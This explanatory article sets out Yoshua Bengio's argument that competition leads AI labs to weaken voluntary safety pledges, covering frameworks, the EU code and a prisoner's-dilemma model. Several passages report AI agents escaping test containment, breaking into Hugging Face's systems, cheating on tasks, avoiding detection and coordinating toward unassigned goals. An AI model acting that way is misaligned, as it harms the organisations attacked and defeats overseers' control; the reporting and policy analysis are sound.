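# Yoshua Bengio on AI company incentives and the limits of voluntary safety commitments

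## Who Bengio is and what the frontier labs promised

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and a professor at the Université de Montréal. He helped found deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data that underlies ChatGPT and its rivals, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Since 2023 he has warned publicly about the technology's dangers and about the companies that build it. He argues that competition pushes these companies to cut corners on safety and that their own promises cannot restrain them, and he wants governments to restrain them by law.

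Bengio says he came late to worrying about AI safety. In an open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he wrote that he had long played down his colleagues' arguments because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, which he calls motivated reasoning. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, changed his mind. In a 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he admitted that, like most of his field, he had thought such abilities were decades away.

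Bengio has interests of his own, though they differ from those of the companies he criticises. Fortune reported in 2023 that he had advised Microsoft and worked with IBM. He is scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to build a form of advanced AI "designed to be trustworthy and safe". On 16 September 2026 Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million (about US$216 million), according to an AFP interview in The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In 2023 he had urged democracies to pay for several non-profit AI labs, so his own organisation now benefits from something close to the policy he recommended. This government funding spares him much of the commercial pressure he describes, but it gives him a stake in governments sharing his view of the danger.

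Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review by about 100 experts of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members to its advisory panel. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026. The Report makes no policy recommendations, and a notice at the front adds that neither it nor its panel endorses any particular regulatory approach. So when Bengio calls for licences or liability, he speaks for himself. He usually makes this distinction clear. In an interview at the launch, Transformer's *The ball is in policymakers' hands* (2026), he said he was speaking as a researcher when he argued that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. But he blurred the distinction a little in the same interview when he said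 that AI was advancing faster than anyone could manage its risks, and that this "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers", which is a view about who should act.

### Promises, frameworks and rules

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety commitments take several forms, which public debate tends to conflate.

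A voluntary commitment is a public safety promise that a company may change or drop, generally without legal penalty. Meta made one in July 2023 when it told the White House that independent experts would help test its models before release. In a comment on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, a reader with experience of such pledges in other industries pointed out that a company that advertises a safety practice and then abandons it may face a claim for deceptive advertising, and that a publicly traded company may have to answer to its shareholders. Those claims depend on the company having misled people, so they would probably not apply to one that withdrew its promise openly.

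A safety framework is a lab's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023 and rewritten in February 2026. Unlike a bare promise, a framework contains a procedure, but the lab can still amend it.

Self-regulation is the wider practice of an industry writing rules and enforcing them on itself, alone or through a body it sets up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun work on such a body to set safety standards. A binding rule, by contrast, is a legal duty that a government or court can enforce against a company. The European Union's AI Act contains such duties. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider of the most advanced models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement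 powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Commission can also demand access to a model for testing, or request that the provider withdraw it from the market.

Bengio was one of nine people who drafted the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), and he chaired one of the three working groups. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and the code gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. A lab that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework, notify the Commission's AI Office of it, state in advance how much risk it would accept, and carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. In exchange, it gets less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose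 AI Code of Practice*.

Companies that do not sign the full code must still comply with the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign and complained of "legal uncertainties", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The code turns the labs' own safety frameworks into evidence for a regulator.

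The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a joint statement in which the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the code called it the best framework of its kind in the world, but "only a part of a wider regulatory regime". They asked the Commission to raise its AI safety unit to 100 staff and open a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. The AI Office had such a channel by August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

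### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 President Biden convened seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight commitments, which appear in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies would:

- have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to look for dangers ("red-teaming"), including help with biological weapons and the ability of a model to copy itself;
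- work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways to mark audio and images as AI-generated;
- publish a report on the capabilities and limits of each significant new model;
- give priority to research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
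- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these commitments are specific enough for an outsider to check, such as whether a company has published a model report. Much of the rest is looser, since a company can "work toward" or "prioritize" almost anything. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful than any released at the time, including GPT-4. None of the eight commitments includes a promise to hold a model back because of its test results.

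The White House called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended them to last until regulation on the same matters came into force. Eight more companies joined that September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) again described the commitments as a bridge to government action.

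On 21 May 2024, ten months after the first pledges, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included most of the White House signatories, along with xAI, Mistral, Samsung, China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If the company could not keep a model below the thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The quotation is from AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

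That is a much stronger promise than anything from 2023, but the text also gives companies several ways around it. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them. It may withhold commercially sensitive details, and it may change its approach as long as it publishes its reasons. A lab about to cross a threshold could therefore move the threshold, explain the change publicly, and still comply with the letter of the pledge. Soon after the summit, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, complained more broadly that the commitments were voluntary and unenforceable, and that companies could break them "without serious repercussions".

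A few labs had already begun doing what the Seoul summit asked of the whole industry. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both date from 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the summit. These early versions followed an if-then pattern: if tests show that a model could, for example, give real help to someone making a biological weapon, then the lab must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. Anthropic graded its models by safety levels, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI scored its models from low to critical in each area of risk and ruled out releasing any that still scored above medium with safeguards in place. The labs later changed several of these promises.

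### How Bengio's position moved

In the spring of 2023 Bengio was the first signatory of an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. In May he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed it too. Bengio's practical demands at that point were modest. He told the BBC that companies building tools like ChatGPT should have to register, and that governments should track and audit their work. He called this "just the minimum thing" that other industries, such as aircraft and pharmaceuticals, already accept. He also wanted ethical training and a form of certification for the people close to these systems.

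Bengio (2023) went further in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, prepared for a US Senate forum on 6 December. He proposed that the developer of a potentially catastrophic system should have to demonstrate its safety before fully training it, and again before deploying it. Registration and audits let a government see what a company is doing, but the government still has to find the problem. Bengio wanted the developer to bear the burden of proof, as with a new drug, so that such a system counts as unsafe until its developer proves otherwise. He expected this to change how companies spend money, because a firm that cannot sell without proof of safety has a reason to pay for safety research. He also wanted regulators to hold an off-switch, and a regulator, "not the CEO of a company", to decide whether a powerful model's weights go public.

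The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the press release that announced the Seoul commitments, included statements from Bengio and some two dozen others. Bengio was pleased that the companies had signed, and he particularly welcomed their promise to halt models that present extreme risks until they could make them safe. He wrote that the commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", but that it was still an important step towards international governance. The setting probably made his tone warmer, since governments gather quotations for a launch to support it, and Bengio was then lead author of the scientific report that had grown out of the same series of summits. In an essay later that year, he was less warm about companies in general, writing that safety and profit do not always align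 and that this conflict of interest is "why we have laws".

The EU code of July 2025 shows what Bengio would accept when an actual law was involved, and it is weaker than what he had asked the Senate for. A signatory needs no prior permission. It decides for itself whether a model's risks are acceptable and reports to the AI Office, which can intervene afterwards.

His tone hardened in 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. In mid-September he told AFP that humanity was losing control of the technology. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, "yet offer no convincing technical solutions", and plead that they are locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). On 8 October he published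 the open letter that urged safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier labs. Days later he and Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

The pause letter came first, and Bengio's most demanding condition for the labs, proof of safety before training, dates from 2023, so his demands have not quite grown steadily more extreme. He never treated a company's word as sufficient. How he speaks of the companies has changed more. He thanked them in 2024 for promising to stop, and in 2026 he was asking their staff to resign. He has also turned more often to international control, with nuclear arms as his model where he once preferred aircraft and drugs. He had already made a nuclear comparison in 2023, when he wrote to the senators that "Governments know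 where uranium is" and that he wanted governments to know where the most advanced models were too.

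## Why he thinks competition makes labs cut corners

Bengio argues that even a decent person running a frontier lab would have reasons to behave much as the current leaders do. He does not accuse those leaders of wanting to do harm. He has made the argument in pieces, most fully in a conversation with Rob Wiblin recorded on 16 April 2026 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice. Put in order, the argument has five steps.

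1. Safety work costs time, money and attention. In an interview from autumn 2023, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, Bengio said that safe AI might be slower and more expensive than the unsafe kind. He compared it with drugs, where by his rough figure safety makes up 97% of the cost. By 2026 he thought that the leading labs had the money and that attention was the scarcer thing.
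2. A lab that pays this cost alone falls behind. In 2023 Bengio worried about newcomers with fewer scruples than the existing labs. They could cut corners on safety and human rights, and "would win the market" because that is cheaper.
3. Falling behind threatens a lab's survival. After talking to people inside the leading companies, Bengio told Wiblin that they were "so focused on short-term survival", meaning staying in the competition, that they put all their attention into small improvements to the current recipe.
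4. Outsiders bear most of the harm from an accident. Economists call such a cost an externality, and pollution is the usual example. The lab alone pays to make its product safer, while everyone shares the damage if it doesn't.
5. So each lab does less about safety than all of them would prefer, even when its leaders mean well. Bengio likens this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which companies and countries make decisions that are "the rational ones, but that are globally bad". He said the labs' narrow focus came from fierce competition and "not because of bad will".

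The evidence that labs fear for their survival is weaker than the rest. Bengio raised this fear when explaining to Wiblin why no lab had invested in his safer design for AI, if it was as good as he believed. A simpler explanation is that the labs doubt it would work, and he conceded that he had not yet published the mathematics. Wiblin put the point more concretely, saying that a leading lab would fall behind its main competitor if it moved 20% of its staff to an untested method and the method failed. But that risk is a reason to avoid any large gamble, whether or not it involves safety.

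Bengio also expects his own design, Scientist AI, to cost no more than present methods and perhaps to perform better, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety is expensive. If he is right, a lab would pay mainly for the switch, and being careful would no longer put it at a competitive disadvantage. The two views are consistent if safety is expensive only with today's methods, which is probably what he thinks.

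### A two-lab example

The prisoner's dilemma comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from Bengio. Labs A and B each decide whether to be careful or cut corners. Each cell shows A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
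| **A cuts corners** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If lab B is careful, lab A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by cutting corners too. A therefore does better by cutting corners, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both cut corners and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. A's managers may dislike this result and still see no better option.

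Suppose both labs now promise publicly to be careful. If breaking the promise carries no penalty, the numbers in the table stay the same, and cutting corners is still each lab's best move. A penalty of 2 for cutting corners makes being careful the best move. A lab that cuts corners alone now gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by being careful. If both cut corners, each gets −1, and either would do better by being careful and getting 0.

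Any penalty above 1 would have this effect if it were certain. When a regulator catches only some offenders, the average penalty must exceed 1, so a penalty of 2 works only if the regulator catches more than half of them. Detection therefore matters as much as the size of the fine, which helps explain why Bengio told The Logic, a Canadian business publication, that he wanted compulsory assessment by independent auditors or insurers.

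Customers could have the same effect by paying a careful lab a premium worth 2. The lab would then get 5 when its rival is careful and 2 when its rival cuts corners, in each case more than it would get by cutting corners itself. But customers have to know which lab is careful. If they recognise the careful lab less than half the time, the premium is worth less than 1 on average, and the lab again does better by cutting corners.

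Verification changes the game in another way. Labs compete over many rounds, one model after another. If each can check what the other did, A can offer to be careful for as long as B is. If B then cheats, it gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, when it could have had 3 every time. Let δ be the value that B puts on the next round compared with the present one, so that δ = 0.5 means it counts for half as much. Keeping the bargain pays if

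3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. A lab that cares even moderately about the future should keep to the deal.

Slow detection weakens the bargain. If B can cheat for n rounds before A responds, the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 1/3. With δ at 0.7, the bargain holds with three rounds of undetected cheating but not four. It also fails if there is no next round. Some people at the labs expect AI to begin designing its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the first lab to do this might gain a permanent lead. A lab that believes this has little reason to fear later retaliation. In the Wiblin interview, Bengio's most urgent request to the companies was that they not use AI they cannot trust to design the next generation.

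Outsiders have only crude ways to check whether anyone is slowing down. 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Pioneer Admits* (2026), an investment site's report on Bengio's Bloomberg interview, suggests watching the data-centre revenue of the chip maker Nvidia. That might reveal a slowdown across the industry, but it could not identify a lab that was cheating. Bengio wants governments to fund research into better verification methods, which could support treaties between powers that distrust each other, such as the United States and China.

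The table also leaves out the public. Even two labs that trusted each other completely could agree on a level of care that suited them both but endangered everyone else, since neither would bear most of the damage. An agreement between labs can therefore leave this externality in place. A rule that covers only some labs leaves the careful ones with a payoff of 0. Bengio stressed that all firms, particularly American ones, must comply with future restrictions, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026).

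### Objections from the labs and from sceptics

Lab leaders accept much of this diagnosis and use it to defend themselves. In June 2026, days after filing to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). In July, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build a slowdown plan, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in September. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed him, according to Digital Journal's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026).

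In terms of the example, these leaders would rather have 3 each than 1 each but will not risk getting 0, as Bengio's argument predicts. This preference is weak evidence of good intentions, since a lab that meant to cut corners would also like its rivals to slow down. Anthropic's critics go further and accuse it of "doom marketing", or advertising a product's power by warning about it. Bengio told the UN Security Council that he understood such distrust, but that many independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour.

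Since at least 2023, Bengio has rejected the objection that China will win if American labs slow down. He told Obsolete that year that it was "a false argument" against regulation. He said Western laws could still protect the Western public from some misuse and accidents, and that governments should also prepare a "Plan B" of defensive systems, developed under democratic control, in case a hostile state built dangerous AI. He also suggested a club of countries that would trade freely with one another and put up barriers against any country that ignored minimum safety standards. These barriers would work like the penalty in the example, but would apply to countries instead of labs. In a 2026 profile by the Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank, he cited the international agreements on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer as precedents.

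These replies only partly meet the objection. If being first matters, rules that slow American labs do help Chinese ones. Plan B requires AI about as capable as an adversary's, which sounds much like staying in the race. The precedents are mixed too. Nobody gained military power from the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Bengio himself recalled in October 2026 that the United States offered in 1946 to put the atomic bomb under international control. He said the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

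His better answer is that winning the race may bring no benefit, because he thinks neither country is ready to build the most advanced AI safely. If he is right, the winner may only be the first to lose control of what it has built. This argument persuades only people who already think the danger is severe.

Some people at the labs argue that a responsible company does more good by staying at the frontier, where it can set standards for the rest. This argument has some merit, since the EU code that Bengio helped draft requires a safety framework of the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI first wrote for themselves. Bengio also grants that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public does.

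Bengio rejects the claim, which he says each American AI company makes, that it must develop the technology first because only it would use it morally. They cannot all be right, and the argument also implies that a lab must match its rivals' pace, however fast, because it can set standards only from the front. Anthropic's rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 is a test of how long a careful lab can resist that pressure.

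Bengio argues that the market doesn't sufficiently punish unsafe AI because some of the harm is an externality, meaning it falls on people other than the company's customers. A company may lose customers if its chatbot gives them bad advice, but they have less reason to notice harm to someone else. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the immediate victim was another company. The breach caused wide alarm, so a lab's concern for its reputation presumably offers some protection. But reputational damage comes after an accident, so it is of little use if the accident is very large.

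Bengio relies on the market at one point, when he suggests in the summary of the Wiblin interview that middle powers such as Canada and Britain could overtake the leading labs by making safety their selling point. That would work only if buyers could tell which AI systems were safe.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, denies that the danger is real. He has argued for years that language models lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that a dangerous machine would need, and that engineers will make AI safe as they build it, as they did with aircraft. If he is right, the reasoning in the two-lab example still holds, but its numbers are wrong. The race would be ordinary competition in which labs that skipped needless precautions saved money and harmed nobody, so the best result for everyone might be for both labs to cut corners.

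Bengio replies first with evidence. At the launch of the International AI Safety Report in February 2026, he told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". By September he could also cite AI agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated toward goals nobody had given them, as he wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* These incidents count against part of LeCun's case, because software evidently doesn't need to understand the physical world to break into a company. But they fall well short of showing that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale Bengio fears.

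Here Bengio relies on an argument about uncertainty. He told Wiblin that he might be wrong and hoped he was. But if nobody knows which side is right, he thinks it is rational to do at least enough to reduce the greatest risks, and he finds even a 1% chance of everyone dying unacceptable. The argument also depends on how much harm precaution would do. Bengio said in 2023 that regulation was "not so terrible", but someone who expects it to delay medical cures or give China a lasting lead might accept a 1% risk that he would not.

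### If the race is a choice

In his September speech, Bengio told the Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature" and that the companies had created it through their own choices. Lab leaders had said they would slow down if they could, and he answered, "They can." This seems to conflict with his explanation in April that competition makes cutting corners the rational decision.

His next sentence was that "we shouldn't count on it", which removes most of the conflict. Incentives can explain what people are likely to do without making other choices impossible. In the two-lab example, A can always choose to be careful, though it loses one point by doing so. Bengio told The Guardian in the same month that a slowdown would "cost them financially", according to The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026). That article describes Amodei's call for a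 slowdown and then says Bengio rejected "that argument", but it is unclear which argument he meant. He is unlikely to have opposed slowing down, since he wants it himself. He may have been rejecting the labs' claim that they are unable to slow down, or doubting that they would do it unprompted. On either reading, he was describing a financial loss that a company can choose to accept.

Bengio did not distinguish between "they" as one lab and "they" as all of them, but the difference matters. If the rest of his argument is right, a lab that slows down alone gives up its place. The labs could all slow down together and be better off, and Altman and Amodei can plainly talk to each other, since both spoke at the same Council session. The claim is much easier to defend for the group, although competition law might make rivals wary of such a deal without a government's approval.

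He also told the Council that this is a race "where everyone loses", which would change the example more than he acknowledged. Suppose lab leaders believed that a winner would probably lose control of its own system, so that being the only one to cut corners was worth only 2 to them. A lab would then do best to be careful if its rival was careful, and to cut corners only if its rival did. Only fear of the other lab would keep the race going. Bengio comes close to saying this in October, when he writes of "the race they believe themselves to be in". But if that fear were the whole problem, two labs that trusted each other's promises could keep them without any penalty for breaking them, and voluntary commitments would have better prospects than he allows. His case for binding rules therefore assumes that the leaders do not yet fear the danger enough to act on it.

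His own history gives some support to that assumption. He has admitted to motivated reasoning, which he told Wiblin came from wanting to feel good about his work: "It's not money." If lab leaders are like him in this, financial incentives are only part of the explanation. A penalty might still restrain them, because it doesn't require them to admit that the work is dangerous.

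## What became of the pledges, and what he says of each lab

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew one of the industry's best-known safety promises, a commitment made in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause work on a model if it could not put the right safeguards in place in time. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, which shaped laws in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the AI policy research organisation GovAI.

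### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic explained the change in terms close to Bengio's own. It wrote that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

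Anthropic also gave a reason that has less to do with rivals. Under its old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could lead to very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. A law that let each company judge its own models would create the same incentive.

The main changes, as Williams and Freund describe them, were these:

| | Earlier policy | Since February 2026 |
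|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic pauses | No promise to pause |
| Security strong enough to stop a foreign state stealing a model | A commitment for more dangerous models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | Once a model could replace a junior researcher, Anthropic had to show that it had made the risks acceptable | A single, higher threshold, at which Anthropic pursues goals it has set itself |
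| Reporting | Reports on individual models | An overall Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some models used only inside the company |

The third row concerns Bengio's most urgent request to the labs, which is not to let AI they cannot trust design its successors. Anthropic now promises less on this point than before.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival whose protections proved more effective, if it could do so at a similar cost.

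The old promise was weaker than many people believed. The first version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. A later version widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had therefore promised to be careful for roughly as long as others were, much like the repeated bargain in the two-lab example. But the exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say the company let people think the promise was firmer than it was.

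They disliked the change at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have raised public alarm, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk while defending a release would do the same. They became more positive because they thought it better to drop a promise openly than to keep one on paper that the company would not honour, and because no other frontier lab explains its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way. Their main remaining worry is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Outsiders must review a Risk Report only if it covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has redacted much of it.

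This is good evidence for Bengio's argument. Anthropic was founded by people who wanted to be more careful than OpenAI, but it concluded that it could not stay careful if its rivals did not. That explanation may be self-serving, since blaming rivals sounds better than admitting a wish to keep selling, but on either account commercial pressure led it to abandon the promise. The case cannot show how Anthropic would have behaved if the promise had still been in force when it had a dangerous model ready to train.

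In June 2026 Anthropic was still arguing that a pause by a single lab would only change who leads the field (Quartz, 2026). But on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Some outlets, including CNN, instead described a pause in releases (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

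Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. This suggests that caution doesn't always seriously hurt a lab, though one day's trading is weak evidence, and six weeks is a short delay for a company that many people thought was ahead. Under its rewritten policy, Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Competition seems to leave the leading lab room for modest caution. Bengio's argument is compatible with this, but he rarely mentions it.

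### The other labs

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that published the 2023 pause letter, graded nine AI companies on safety. Seven outside reviewers scored them on 37 indicators in six categories, relying mostly on published material and a survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed. The industry's weakest category was existential safety, which includes keeping control of very advanced AI.

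There is reason for some caution about the grades. The institute has long campaigned for drastic action on AI risk, and its panel included prominent researchers who share its concern, one of them a professor at Bengio's own university. All three companies that failed had ignored the survey, which may partly explain their marks. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need.

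The reviewers also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, which they called "moving the goalposts". This finding is more useful than the grades for testing Bengio's claim, because readers can check it by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies.

Four competitors loosened similar promises, as Bengio would predict, but competition may not be the only cause. Williams and Freund had feared that other labs would use Anthropic's change as an excuse. The original promises may also have been badly designed. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, maintains that making such specific commitments was a mistake.

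### Who decided about Mythos

Bengio's sharpest comment on a single company is about Anthropic, in a case where it had been cautious. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Because attackers could use the same ability, the company gave access only to a small group of firms so that they could repair important systems first. The initial firms were all American technology companies, and the Bank of England had to press Anthropic to give British banks access.

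In *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, Bengio told Nolan (2026) that it made no sense for private individuals to be "deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else". He wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee such decisions, and he wanted governments, especially the US government, to make companies take care not to damage critical infrastructure abroad.

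Bengio was not asking for Mythos to be available to everyone. In the same interview, he warned that powerful models with public weights could be even more dangerous because users can remove the safeguards. The same objection applies to Mistral, whose customers can remove controls as well as add them.

The Mythos case adds to his argument about competition by showing that even if a lab keeps every promise and makes sensible choices, the people who bear the consequences have no say in them. An independent regulator would fix this for its own citizens, but an American regulator might well have favoured American firms too, and foreign banks would still have been asking for access. Bengio seems aware of the problem, since he told Nolan that oversight "has to be an international affair". He also thought any meaningful response would need an agreement with China, whose best models he put about six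 months behind.

### The labs ask to slow down

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had escaped test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Both paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to Huamani (2026) in *‘Gambling with our lives’*.

On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed that labs admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then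 seek a deal with authoritarian states. He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

Amodei and Bengio now agree on much of the problem. Amodei writes of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". But he thinks the pause Bengio called for in 2023 made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weaker ones they had. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

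They differ more over what a well-meaning lab can achieve by itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a follow-up essay, asked for legislation but also defended what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He gives the example of recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the two-lab example, this would work like the premium that customers might pay a careful lab, except that the lab would gain talent instead of money.

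The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is the best evidence for Amodei's view, and Bengio's argument does not explain it well. But rivals copied the written policy, which was fairly easy, while the promises to pause, which could have stopped a product, did not survive. That is evidence against Amodei's view. He admits another difficulty, which is that his strategy works best for the leading company, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

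Amodei's critics ask why he should set the pace. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would suit the leader. In October, an AI bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked, and safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

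The labs' plan for a standards body raises the same problem. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed that the United States set up a mostly industry-funded organisation to test the most powerful models before release. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The proposed body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers.

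The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they now plan to go ahead without federal oversight and hope to launch the authority by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors, but nobody has yet explained how it would enforce the standards.

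This is a weaker form of self-regulation than FINRA's. FINRA is a private body, but a federal agency supervises it and brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. The planned body would have neither feature, so a lab that disliked a ruling could presumably leave. It also falls short of what Bengio has asked for since 2023, because it would leave the final decision about a dangerous model with the industry that makes it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, though as a smaller competitor he has his own reasons to fear rules that they write.

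The body might still do some good. Shared tests and certified auditors would make it easier for rivals to check on one another, and the repeated bargain in the two-lab example depends on such checks. Large customers might eventually require certification. But none of this would bind a company that didn't join.

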